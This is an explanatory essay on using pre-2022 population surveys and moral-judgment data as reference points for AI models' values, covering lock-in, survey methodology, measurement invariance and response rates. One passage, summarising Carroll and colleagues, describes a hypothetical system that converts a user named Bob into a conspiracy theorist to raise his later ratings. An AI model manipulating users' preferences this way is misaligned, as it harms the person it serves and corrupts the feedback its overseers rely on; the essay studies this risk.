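# Population surveys and pre-2022 moral judgment datasets as reference points for the values of AI models

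## Why answers given before chatbots are proposed as a yardstick

In a value survey, researchers ask large numbers of people what matters to them, what they approve of and what they would forbid. The World Values Survey, an international research project, has asked such questions around the world for decades. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organisation, polls people in the United States and abroad, and psychologists have gathered moral judgments online from volunteers and paid workers. Since about 2022, researchers have also put such questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and used the human answers as a yardstick for the models' answers.

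Much of this material predates November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some researchers consider its age an advantage. Answers to a 2018 questionnaire, for example, are AI-free, meaning that generative AI could not have shaped the respondents' views or written their replies. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) uses three surveys from before 2020 for this reason, the largest of them covering 6,813 doctoral students. For that study, it was enough that a human had written each answer. A yardstick for values has to meet more conditions, and the case for an AI-free one starts with how models acquire values.

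### Where a model's values come from

Researchers usually use "a model's values" to mean the positions its answers express on questions that facts alone do not settle. The first source of these values is pretraining, in which developers train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that if the people who wrote the text answered a question in different ways, training pushes the model to give each answer roughly as often as they did.

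Developers then adjust the model in a second phase, post-training. They fine-tune it on examples of good replies and use human ratings. Annotators mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each response a score (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, 2026). Further training steers the language model toward responses with high scores. Some developers also use written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic intends for its model Claude. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, to produce synthetic examples and to rank responses.

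It is hard to predict how a model's pretraining text, raters and written principles will combine to shape its values. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied an earlier Anthropic model. It was pretrained mostly on English text and rated mostly by North Americans, but its written principles encouraged perspectives from outside the United States. The researchers could not tell beforehand which of these would influence the model most.

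Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, questioned open models at intervals during post-training to see when their stances changed. Most of the change came early, during fine-tuning on example replies. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. When they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-generated tasks, the probability of a neutral stance rose by only 0.01, while that of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Later preference training on standard ratings data changed little. WildChat probably made the model more neutral because its replies came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to give neutral answers. If so, the Llama model acquired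 its stance from another model, through data that could be mistaken for a record of human conversation.

### The circularity worry

That example concerns models learning from models, but the larger worry is that chatbots' views will reach new models through people. If people adopt views from chatbots, and developers then train and check the next model against what people think, they are partly checking it against the views of earlier chatbots.

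Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) formalize the worry in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. One model and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes private observations and also consults the model, which forms its view by pooling theirs. The model gives each person's view a weight λ₁, and each person gives the model's view a weight λ₂. Nobody corrects for the model's view already containing their own, so everyone counts the same evidence twice, and the error repeats as they keep consulting the model. The group still finds the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but above 1 it settles on something false with growing confidence. With a hundred people and one model, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1.

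In this simple model, people never talk to each other or check facts, and they estimate something that has a true value, which moral questions may not have. The result arises because developers mistakenly treat human preference data as independent of the AI when the AI has already influenced it. The same mistake is relevant to surveys, because chatbots may have influenced the answers to a poll taken today. How much chatbots have changed opinion is an empirical question, but the worry requires only that the effect is not negligible.

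Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what an AI system should aim at when it can change the preferences by which people judge it. The usual formalism, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, rules for how actions change states, and one fixed reward function that scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add a set of possible mental conditions of the person, written θ, each with its own reward function R_θ, and let the system's actions change θ as well as the state. There may then be no course of action that is best under the reward function of every θ the person could reach. They call such a case normatively ambiguous, because someone has to decide which θ's reward function to judge by.

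In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He would never want to see them now, but would always want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. If the system maximizes the total of Bob's ratings, each based on his preferences at that moment, it loses 100 points on the first exposure and gains 100 on each later one, so over three or more steps it converts him. If the system instead judges everything by Bob's initial preferences, its behavior depends on when they were recorded. It leaves him alone if they were recorded before the exposure, but if they were recorded afterwards, it keeps him a conspiracy theorist even if he later changes his mind.

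Much of the appeal of an AI-free yardstick is that the date of the record determines whether the rule protects Bob or endorses what the system did to him. But Carroll and colleagues also show a drawback, which is that a system that serves only a person's initial preferences locks them in and hinders changes of mind that the person would have been right to make. One alternative is to judge by the preferences people would have had if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the formalism could extend to whole societies, where the analogue would be the answers people would give today had chatbots never spread. Nobody can survey that population, and the pre-2022 record is the last measurement from before its history diverged from ours. Each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare either invites unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system does nothing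 in many settings.

### The argument and its premises

Written out, the argument for an AI-free yardstick goes as follows.

1. Asking people what they value measures what they value.
2. Answers from before November 2022 are free of AI influence.
3. The record still describes the people whose values matter.
4. The model under test has not already absorbed the record.
5. Closeness to the record is informative about alignment.

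Therefore, comparing a model's answers with those people gave before 2022 provides evidence about the model's alignment that is not corrupted by AI's influence on people. The argument depends on all five premises, and each could be false.

Surveys fail to measure values if respondents mean different things by the same words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that people define even truthfulness, which nearly everyone endorses, in conflicting ways. Surveys also fail if the answers reflect something other than values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) separates values, which are supposed to be what people really care about, from preferences, which depend on how they currently understand their options. One World Values Survey item asks whether employers should favour nationals over immigrants when jobs are scarce, and a respondent's answer may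 depend on a belief about the labour market as much as on any value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) raises a more radical objection by treating values as constructed in particular social and cultural settings, not as abstract things that people possess. On that view, a questionnaire may not measure anything stable outside the setting in which it is given.

The premise that older answers are free of AI influence is nearly true if "AI" means text generators, but false if it includes recommender systems. *Synthetic social data* (2025) describes two ways in which text generators can affect newer answers: respondents use AI tools to fill in questionnaires, and chatbots may shift the opinions that respondents then state as their own. Neither could have happened on any scale in 2018. But recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on video sites and social media,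 were in wide use long before ChatGPT, and Carroll and colleagues treat them as a leading case of technology with an incentive to change its users' preferences.

Old answers stop being relevant if people have since changed their minds. A small experiment in a different field shows how such change can mislead. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers tuned an AI evaluator of research ideas to one round of human ratings. In the next round, ideas from the AI scored 0.29 points higher, which looked like an improvement. But one human-written idea, resubmitted unchanged, had risen by 0.44. This repeated idea was the only sign that the raters had become more generous, and after correcting for that, no gain remained. Changes in human judgment could distort a yardstick for AI values in the same way. If answers have changed since 2022, the old record also cannot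 show whether AI caused the change or it would have happened anyway.

The premise that the model has not absorbed the record fails if its training text included the survey questions, the scoring rules or the published results. The model could then reproduce a country's answers as it might reproduce a census table. The longer a survey has been public, the more often its results will have appeared in reports, textbooks and news stories, and so in training text. Choosing an old record to ensure that AI did not influence the answers therefore makes it more likely that the record is no longer relevant and that the model has absorbed it.

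Finally, a close match between a model's answers and a population's could be uninformative for two reasons. First, a model's choice among fixed options may not predict what it does when a user asks for advice. Durmus and colleagues concede that these surveys were not designed for language models and have limited validity for that purpose. Second, even if the choice does predict behaviour, the population's answers may be a poor guide to how a model ought to behave. How much the second reason matters depends on what the yardstick is for.

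### Describing, comparing versions, setting a target

A researcher may want only to describe a model. Durmus and colleagues say they aim to measure which perspectives a model over- or under-represents, without prescribing how it should reflect human values. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) also defends describing without prescribing, and builds a World Values Benchmark on survey data to do it. She also argues that people, institutions and models continually shape each other's values, which is in some tension with using any fixed standard. This descriptive use depends little on the argument above. If a model's answers resemble those of Canadians in 2018 more than those of Russians in 2018, that remains true however much either country has changed.

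Testing for change between versions requires even less of a human record. Bhatia and colleagues measured drift without any human answers, by putting the same 550 questions to a model at two points in training and subtracting one set of stance probabilities from the other. A human record adds a sense of scale. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) described the gap between models and the American public as about the size of the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, which means more to most readers than a numerical distance. For this purpose, the record must stay the same and the newer version must not have absorbed more of it than the older one, but the answers in it need not be right.

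Using the record to set the alignment target, the values a model is meant to follow, requires every premise in the list and a moral claim as well. The lock-in described by Carroll and colleagues also applies fully to this use. A developer who trains a model to satisfy old answers puts pressure on people's values, which an auditor who only consults those answers does not. The developer also risks a Goodhart effect, in which a measure loses its meaning once people optimize it.

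### From what people say to what a model should say

Even a flawless survey finding that 70% of a country approves of some practice would not show what a model should tell a user who asks about it. That conclusion also requires the premise that models ought to say what most people say, which no survey can establish.

There are good reasons to doubt this yardstick. Majorities have held views that almost no one would now want a machine to repeat. Majorities also differ between groups, and Santurkar and colleagues note that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects treating human preferences as normatively basic, meaning that they need no further justification. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further and argues against aligning AI to aggregated preferences at all, because it holds that even coherent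 and locally legitimate preferences often drive societies toward dysfunction. Developers do not claim to follow survey results either. Askell and colleagues write that by good values they mean genuine care combined with practical wisdom, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values".

The reply is that a baseline can be useful without being an ideal. Durmus and colleagues asked their model a Pew question about whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The model's answer may be the better one, but the comparison shows that the model gave a near-certain answer to a question that divides people everywhere the researchers looked. The developer then has to say whether anyone intended that. Without the human figures, the skew would have been invisible.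 This seems to justify using the yardstick for diagnosis, as Santurkar and colleagues do when they call theirs "a probe rather than a benchmark", but it does not justify using it as a target.

Comparing only majority answers would also miss the difference in this example, since most Americans and the model agree on democracy but their answers are spread differently. Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it is as likely as that population to give each response to any given prompt. If 60% of the population agree with a statement, the model should agree in about 60% of repeated trials. They also describe Overton-pluralistic models, which lay out all the reasonable answers in a response, and steerably pluralistic models, which take on a particular perspective when asked to. Survey data are the natural test only for the distributional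 ideal. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists the datasets of Santurkar and of Durmus as the widely used ones.

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that post-training works against this ideal because, unlike pretraining, it doesn't tend to reproduce the spread of opinion. In their tests, most models moved further from the human distribution after post-training. For one version of Google's Gemma, the distance from American answers grew from 0.36 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 means identical. They do not conclude that every model should match the human distribution. A model that did so would give harmful answers as often as people do, someone would have to choose which population to match, and there are no data on how people answer many open-ended questions. The ideal suits a model that simulates public opinion for research, but it suits a customer-service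 assistant poorly, and a person asking for advice is unlikely to want an answer drawn at random from the range of public opinion.

### Some survey terms

Any of these comparisons is only as good as its human side, and survey researchers have a vocabulary for what can go wrong there.

In a **probability sample**, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, as when researchers draw addresses at random from a complete list of households. Because researchers know these chances, they can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the true population value. Many cheaper surveys use people who signed up to answer questionnaires. For example, the human baseline in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) comes from 500 Americans in a commercial opt-in panel, and any given American's chance of being included is unknown.

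The **response rate** is the share of eligible people selected for a survey who complete it. Many surveys now use a panel, a group that agrees to answer repeatedly. Their cumulative response rate also counts refusals at recruitment and later dropout. If 30% of those invited join, 80% of them stay and 90% of those answer a given questionnaire, the cumulative rate is about 22%. Nonresponse bias arises when people who answer differ from people who do not on what the survey measures, so a low rate does not by itself make a survey wrong.

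**Survey mode** is how researchers collect answers, such as face to face, by telephone, on paper or on the web. People may admit things in an online survey that they would not tell an interviewer, so a change of mode can look like a change of values. A **wave** is one round of a repeated survey. Durmus and colleagues took 353 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, so a comparison with that wave uses answers from the years when its interviews took place.

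**Weighting** corrects a sample whose make-up differs from the population's. Suppose graduates form half of a sample but 35% of the country. Each graduate's answer then counts as 0.7 of a person's and each non-graduate's as 1.3. If 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates agree with a statement, the raw figure is 50% and the weighted figure is 47%. The opt-in survey of 500 Americans used a common extension called raking, which adjusts the weights until the sample matches official totals for several traits. That survey used race, age, income, gender, region and education. Weighting corrects only imbalances that researchers know about and have totals for. If graduates who take part are more trusting than graduates who decline, weighting by education will not correct the difference.

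## The World Values Survey and other cross-national value surveys

The World Values Survey (WVS) grew out of the European Values Study, which asks Europeans many of the same questions. Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, started the WVS in 1981, and its first wave was mainly European. Researchers have completed seven waves, interviewing people in more than 120 countries and territories, and began an eighth in 2024. Anyone can download the answers for free, which is probably one reason so many comparisons between language models and people use them.

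### How teams collect the answers

A national team runs the survey in each country under common rules. It translates the questionnaire and plans the sample, and a scientific committee reviews the sampling plan before interviews begin.

In the guidelines for its data from 1981 to 2008, the World Values Survey (2013) preferred a full probability sample but allowed quota sampling where a probability sample was too expensive. An interviewer with a quota has to find, say, three men and three women in certain age bands, and has some choice about whom to approach. The guidelines limited this choice by requiring teams to pick at least 30 areas at random, then small clusters within them at random, and by letting interviewers fill quotas only inside a cluster. Interviewers still chose individuals non-randomly within each cluster, which favours people who are at home and willing to talk.

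For wave 7, the World Values Survey reports using probability samples, with a target effective sample size of 1,200 for countries of more than two million people, 1,000 for smaller countries, and 1,500 for large, diverse ones such as China and the United States. The effective sample size is the number of people, chosen at random from the whole country, who would give the same precision as the actual sample. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so 2,000 interviews in a hundred villages may have an effective size of only 1,200. At that size, the margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points on a question that divides a country evenly. A minority that makes up a tenth of the country would account for about 120 people, and the margin for that group would be about 9 points.

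The master questionnaire exists in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish, and each national team must translate it into every language that at least 15% of the country's population speaks. In India, interviewers used only Hindi, which seems to satisfy the rule, although most Indians have a different mother tongue. Most interviews in wave 7 took place face to face, but the Canadian and Dutch teams used the web, the Japanese team used the post, and the American team combined web and telephone.

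### When wave 7 took place

The official dates of wave 7 are 2017 to 2022, but the Indian interviews took place in June and July 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT. The other interviews began in Bolivia in January 2017 and ended in Britain in September 2022. The interview dates come from the fieldwork table in the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, published by GESIS, the German institute that archives the European data. According to the European Values Study, a final update in April 2024 added the Indian interviews to the data.

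The current release of wave 7 is not entirely AI-free because it includes India, the world's most populous country. Chatbots are very unlikely to have had much effect on face-to-face interviews in Hindi at the time, but researchers who need AI-free data can exclude India or use the 2022 release, which does not include it.

The spread of survey dates also affects comparisons between other countries. Americans answered in the spring of 2017 and Canadians in October 2020, so differences in their answers could reflect the three-year gap and the pandemic as much as the country they live in.

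Researchers often use a joint file that combines wave 7 with the European Values Study of 2017 to 2021. It covers 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories. The European study surveyed 36 of these and the WVS 66, including ten that both surveyed. The two organisations wrote their questionnaires separately, so the joint file keeps only the questions they share. It has 231 variables, compared with 613 in the WVS file. France, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden are among the 26 countries that only the European study covered, so they have no recent data on the questions that only the WVS asks.

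### What interviewers ask

*The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) lists the twelve items behind one widely used index, which illustrate the main question formats. For some items, respondents agree or disagree with a statement, such as "men make better political leaders than women". For others, they rate how far something, such as divorce, abortion or homosexuality, can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

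In a third format, respondents must choose between priorities. From a list that includes independence, imagination and obedience, they pick a few qualities that children should learn. They also choose the most important and second most important of four national goals, one of which is "protecting freedom of speech". This format records priorities rather than approval, so a respondent who leaves out obedience may still value it.

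Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel used ten such indicators to draw a map of the world's cultures. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, the other from survival to self-expression values. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) describes the traditional end of the first as deference to authority, strong national pride, close ties between parents and children, and rejection of divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. These answers place a respondent toward the traditional end or the survival end:

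| Toward traditional values | Toward survival values |
|---|---|
| God is very important in the respondent's life | Economic and physical security come before self-expression and quality of life |
| Children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence and determination | The respondent is not very happy |
| Abortion is never justifiable | The respondent has not signed a petition and would not |
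| The respondent is very proud of their nationality | Homosexuality is never justifiable |
| More respect for authority would be a good thing | One has to be very careful about trusting people |

The axes come from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions that could account for the correlations among many items. Each item has a loading on each axis, which measures how strongly the item correlates with that axis. To score a respondent on an axis, analysts put the ten answers on a common scale, weight them based on the loadings and add them up. A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores. The two axes account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on these ten indicators.

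Researchers have also placed language models on this map. Several of the ten items, including those on national pride and signing petitions, are odd questions for a model, which has no nationality and has never been asked to sign a petition.

The Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, which began in 2002, are the other main cross-national source. Pew writes the questions centrally and hires local firms to do the interviews. Its questions are tied more closely to current events than those of the WVS. Many concern the economy, the United States and China, or confidence in particular foreign leaders, though some cover the more lasting subjects of democracy and religion. Of the 2,556 questions that Durmus and colleagues collected for their study of an Anthropic model, 2,203 came from Pew. Pew has more questions than the WVS, but those about leaders who have left office are of little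 use for measuring people's current values.

### Who and what is missing

The Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* puts the survey's coverage at almost 90% of the world's population, a figure that counts every country that has taken part since 1981. The organisers had hoped to reach 80 countries in Wave 7. That wave has no data from South Africa, Saudi Arabia or Israel, which all took part earlier, or from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has about 100 million people. Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe are the only sub-Saharan African countries it surveyed, though it did survey Andorra, which has some 80,000 inhabitants.

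Within each country, the wave 7 rules cover adults who have lived in a private household there for at least six months, whatever their citizenship. This excludes prisoners, soldiers in barracks, residents of care homes, homeless people and recent arrivals. People who speak only a minority language are eligible, but interviewers cannot question them without a translated questionnaire. The survey also misses people who refuse to take part.

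The WVS also has no section on how an adviser should treat the person asking for advice, such as when to give unwelcome news or keep a confidence. Its questionnaire covers family, work, religion, politics, national identity and the environment, and mostly asks for people's views as citizens. It therefore provides no reference point for some of the values that matter most in a chatbot.

### Averages over countries and over people

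Some comparisons set a model against a "global" average, and the result can depend on how researchers calculate that average. If three countries have 1.4 billion, 10 million and 400,000 people, and 30%, 80% and 90% of them respectively agree with a statement, the plain average of the three percentages is 67%. But only about 428 million of the 1,410 million people agree, or 30%. A model that agrees 65% of the time would look typical by the first calculation and far from typical by the second.

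Pooling all the respondents does not solve the problem, because the joint file has about 1,500 people per survey whether the country is large or small. The ten countries that both organisations surveyed would also count twice. In a plain average over all 92 countries and territories, one Andorran has more than 15,000 times the weight of one Indian. Weighting each country by its population corrects this, but the result then depends heavily on the quality of the Indian and Chinese surveys, and it still describes only the countries in the file.

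### Whether the items measure the same thing everywhere

Comparing countries on a value also requires measurement invariance, meaning that the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each of them. In simplified form, the model behind the usual tests is

y = τ + λη + ε

Here η is how strongly a person holds the value, and y is the person's answer to one item. The loading λ is how much the expected answer changes when η increases by one unit, the intercept τ is the expected answer when η is zero, and ε is everything else that affects the answer.

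Sokolov distinguishes three levels of invariance. Configural invariance requires that the same items measure the same value in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a given difference in the value changes the answers by the same amount everywhere. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Suppose two countries have the same loading (λ = 1) and the same average level of the value (η = 4), but the intercept τ is 0 in one and 1.5 in the other because of a translation or a habit of polite agreement. The average answers will be 4 and 5.5, although both populations hold the value equally strongly.

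Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found little evidence that people hold consistent orientations matching the map's two dimensions. Welzel's revised dimensions, secular and emancipative values, did somewhat better. But none of these measures seemed comparable outside a few advanced post-industrial democracies.

Their test of emancipative values included only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and Sokolov repeated it with all ten. The index of emancipative values combines twelve items on personal autonomy, sexual and reproductive choice, gender equality and political voice. The index failed even the configural test. In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was negative, statistically insignificant or below 0.3, a common minimum.

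The items on divorce, abortion and homosexuality were more comparable across countries. They failed the strict tests of equal loadings and intercepts but passed a looser one that tolerates small differences. In the fourth wave, they passed only after Sokolov removed Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. In countries like these, views on homosexuality were less closely related to views on divorce and abortion than they were elsewhere. Correcting for such differences changed the country averages only moderately. In waves 3 to 6, the raw and corrected averages correlated at between 0.82 and 0.94.

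Welzel rejects the standard behind these tests. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (Welzel, 2016), a reply to another critic, he argues that scholars who insist on internal coherence discard measures with strong "external linkages", meaning those that relate to other things as theory predicts. For instance, countries that score high on emancipative values also tend to be more democratic. On this view, the index describes societies, so it matters little if its items correlate weakly within a single country.

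Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, add a mathematical argument. If a country's average answer is close to one end of the scale, its answers cannot vary much. On a scale from 1 to 10, the standard deviation can be as high as 4.5 if the average is 5.5, but only about 1.3 if the average is 1.2. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, correlations between items tend to be weak, so the test can fail even if people in both countries understand the question identically.

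Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. One dispute is over whether a value index is like a price index, which includes bread and rent whether or not their prices move together, or like a thermometer, whose readings all depend on one underlying quantity. Welzel and colleagues answered with a mathematical proof in *Against the Mainstream*.

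The arithmetic is correct, so a failed test does not prove different understandings. But some of Sokolov's loadings were negative, and a lack of room on the scale only pushes correlations toward zero; it does not by itself make them negative. The choice format may partly explain the negative loadings, because picking one goal makes picking another less likely.

If the critics are right, the distance between a model and a country on the map has no fixed meaning, and researchers should instead compare answers item by item or use the three items on divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Even then, the same answer can reflect different values.

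Welzel's seemingly more permissive position gives little support for applying the index to language models. Welzel justifies the index by its links with other features of societies, such as their level of democracy, and models do not have these features. To use the same defence, researchers would have to show that scores on the index predict something about models, such as the advice they give.

### Invented interviews

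Survey researchers also have to consider whether every interview took place. In *Don't Get Duped*, Kuriakose and Robbins (2015) looked for fraud in which someone copies a genuine interview and changes a few answers. They flagged a survey if more than 5% of its respondents matched another respondent on over 85% of the questions. Of the more than 1,000 surveys they examined, they flagged nearly one in five. The rate was 5% in rich countries and 26% elsewhere, according to Good Authority's *Can you trust international surveys*. They tested surveys from projects including the WVS and Pew's Global Attitudes, according to a 2016 statistics blog post of the same title.

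The 85% threshold came partly from simulations. Kuriakose and Robbins generated 100,000 artificial surveys, each with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes-or-no questions, and no two respondents matched on more than 85% of the questions. Pew researchers Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016) object in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* to the simulations' assumption that answers to every question apparently split evenly, whereas many questions in real surveys have a clear majority answer.

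Two random people agree half the time on a question that splits 50 to 50, but 82% of the time on one that splits 90 to 10. Over a hundred questions of the second type, a given pair has a more than one-in-ten chance of exceeding the threshold, and each respondent can be paired with 999 others. Simmons and colleagues found that the method also flagged high-quality American surveys that nobody suspected of fraud. Value surveys in religiously uniform countries should be especially prone to false alarms, which may explain part of the gap between rich and poor countries.

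Robbins accepted part of this. In Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016), he stressed that a flag is a reason to investigate, not a finding of fraud. The one-in-five figure is therefore a poor estimate of how common fraud is. But Robbins also reported that the method had led the Arab Barometer, a survey project he directs, to some fabricated interviews.

In *How Worried Should We Be?*, Castorena, Cohen and colleagues (2023) had an unusual chance to measure how much fabricated interviews affect survey results. During a survey of 1,500 Venezuelans in 2016 and 2017, they caught interviewers inventing answers and replaced 460 fraudulent interviews while fieldwork was still going on. They could then compare the results containing the fraudulent interviews with the results containing the replacements.

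The invented interviews in Venezuela hardly changed the correlations between answers. Averages differed significantly on at most 13% of the 113 attitude questions, and only by about a tenth of a standard deviation, because the interviewers had invented plausible answers. But the invented answers varied less than real ones on 82% of the questions. This is a particular problem for tests of distributional match, which compare the spread of a model's answers with a population's. In most surveys, though, the share of invented interviews is probably below 5%, so the effect would be much smaller than in Venezuela.

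### Guarded answers

Respondents may also hide what they think. Sokolov imagines a woman in a Muslim-majority country who finds homosexuality as acceptable as divorce but, under severe social pressure, tells the interviewer that it is completely unjustifiable. Sokolov argues that such answers should not distort the national average much, because tolerance in these countries really is low. But the evidence for low tolerance comes largely from answers given under the same pressure. The average is nearly right if one person in fifty conceals a tolerant view but not if one in five does, and researchers cannot tell which is the case from answers to a direct question.

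Political pressure affects answers in the same way. Wave 7 includes face-to-face interviews in China, Iran, Russia and Venezuela, where respondents may think it risky to answer a stranger's question about their confidence in the government.

Researchers can use a list experiment in such cases. They give half the sample three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many each person agrees with. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.9, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has revealed their view of it. The standard WVS questionnaire asks its questions directly, so its figures for these countries reflect what people were willing to tell an interviewer. This is probably less of a problem for questions about what children should learn than for questions about the state.

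### What a comparison can rest on

The most reliable reference point in these surveys is the spread of answers to one question in one country at a known date, such as how Nigerians rated divorce in the weeks around New Year 2018. Researchers can say with some confidence whether a model's answers fall inside that spread or far outside it. Researchers who use an index must also assume that its items measure the same thing, and those who use a world average must assume that the missing countries resemble the surveyed ones.

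Even a single item records a person's position but not their reasons for it. Two people may both rate divorce 3 out of 10, one because of scripture and the other because a separation hurt their children.

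## Falling response rates and the move from interviews to web questionnaires

Most people in the World Values Survey answered an interviewer face to face. Such interviews are expensive, fewer people agree to them each decade, and some of the best-known surveys are replacing them with questionnaires that respondents fill in alone, on the web or on paper. Both changes can distort the results used as a reference point, since refusals leave some people out and the new format can change how the rest answer.

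### How far response rates have fallen

Telephone polls show the decline most clearly. The response rate of Pew's telephone polls fell from 37% in 1996 to 9% in 2014, according to *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys* by Keeter, Hatley and colleagues. By 2018 it was 6%, according to Pew Research Center's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019). Pew suspects that the drop was partly due to robocalls and to phone software that sometimes labels pollsters' calls as spam.

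By then Pew was doing most of its American polling online, through the American Trends Panel, the source of the human answers in Santurkar and colleagues' comparison of models with the American public. Pew recruits the members by posting letters to randomly chosen addresses, so the panel starts out as a probability sample. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* for August 2026 gives two very different response rates. Of the 5,602 panelists whom Pew invited that month, 92% answered. The cumulative rate was 3%. Only 12% of the people selected for the recruitment surveys had responded to them, 74% of those invited to join had agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active:

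0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.92 ≈ 0.033

The cumulative rate is the relevant one because the panel is supposed to represent American adults, not just people who stay in panels. The results leave out people who threw away the first letter as well as those who skipped the August questionnaire. A panel can also have a higher per-survey rate than another but a lower cumulative rate. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, uses a panel that NORC recruits partly by sending interviewers to people's doors. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* for July 2026 reports that 24.9% of households joined and 29.7% of the members invited to that survey completed it, for a cumulative rate of 7.4%. Pew's members were three times as likely to answer a given questionnaire, but AP-NORC's poll got answers from more than twice the share of people originally selected.

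One-off surveys can still get much higher response rates if the organisers spend enough. For its National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS), Pew wrote to 19,860 addresses in 2026, with two dollar bills visible through the envelope. It later sent a paper questionnaire and a five-dollar bill to households that had not replied, and gave everyone who took part another ten dollars. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* reports a response rate of 30%, with nearly half of the respondents using the paper form. Pew then weights the American Trends Panel, which has a 3% response rate, to match NPORS on religion, party and internet use, traits that the census does not record.

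The General Social Survey (GSS), which NORC has run since 1972, is the main long record of American attitudes. Its interviewers visited people at home, and from 1975 to 2012 at least 70% of those selected took part, according to *A Nonresponse Bias Analysis of the 2021 General Social Survey* (Tanenbaum, Geistwhite and Wells, 2023). The response rate had fallen to 59.5% by 2018. Because of the pandemic, NORC sent letters asking people to answer the 2021 survey on the web, and the rate dropped to 17.4%. It rose to 50.5% in 2022, when NORC combined web questionnaires with home interviews.

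### When a low rate distorts the answers

Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, use the statistician Jelke Bethlehem's formula for nonresponse bias:

bias of the respondents' average ≈ Cov(π, Y) / π̄

Here π is a person's response propensity, the probability that they answer if selected, and π̄ is its average over the population. Y is the person's answer, coded 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no question. The covariance, Cov(π, Y), is positive if people with higher values of Y are more likely to respond, and zero if propensity and answer are unrelated.

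Suppose half of a population holds some view, and 3.3% of those who hold it respond to a survey, compared with 2.7% of everyone else. If researchers invite 100,000 people, 1,650 holders and 1,350 others respond, so 55% of respondents hold the view. The formula gives the same bias of 5 points, since the covariance is 0.0015 and the average propensity is 0.03. If the two rates are instead 33% and 27%, ten times as many people respond, but the result is still 55% because the covariance and the average propensity both grow tenfold. A survey with a 3% response rate can therefore have the same bias as one with a 30% response rate.

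Low response rates are still a warning. If half the population holds a view, and holders and non-holders differ in response rate by 0.6 percentage points, the bias is half a point when the overall rate is 30% and 5 points when it is 3%. The largest possible bias also grows as the rate falls. When 70% of people respond, the survey cannot put the share of holders above 71%, because even if every holder responds, the remaining respondents are non-holders. When 30% respond, every respondent could be a holder.

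That last example requires half the population to hold the view, and real surveys are far from such extremes on politics. Keeter and colleagues matched the cellphone numbers in a Pew poll to a national voter file to learn something about the people who had not responded. Registered Democrats made up 20% of both respondents and nonrespondents, and registered Republicans made up 14% of respondents and 13% of nonrespondents. Pew's polls also overstated voter registration by about as much in 2014 as in 1996, although the response rate had fallen by three quarters.

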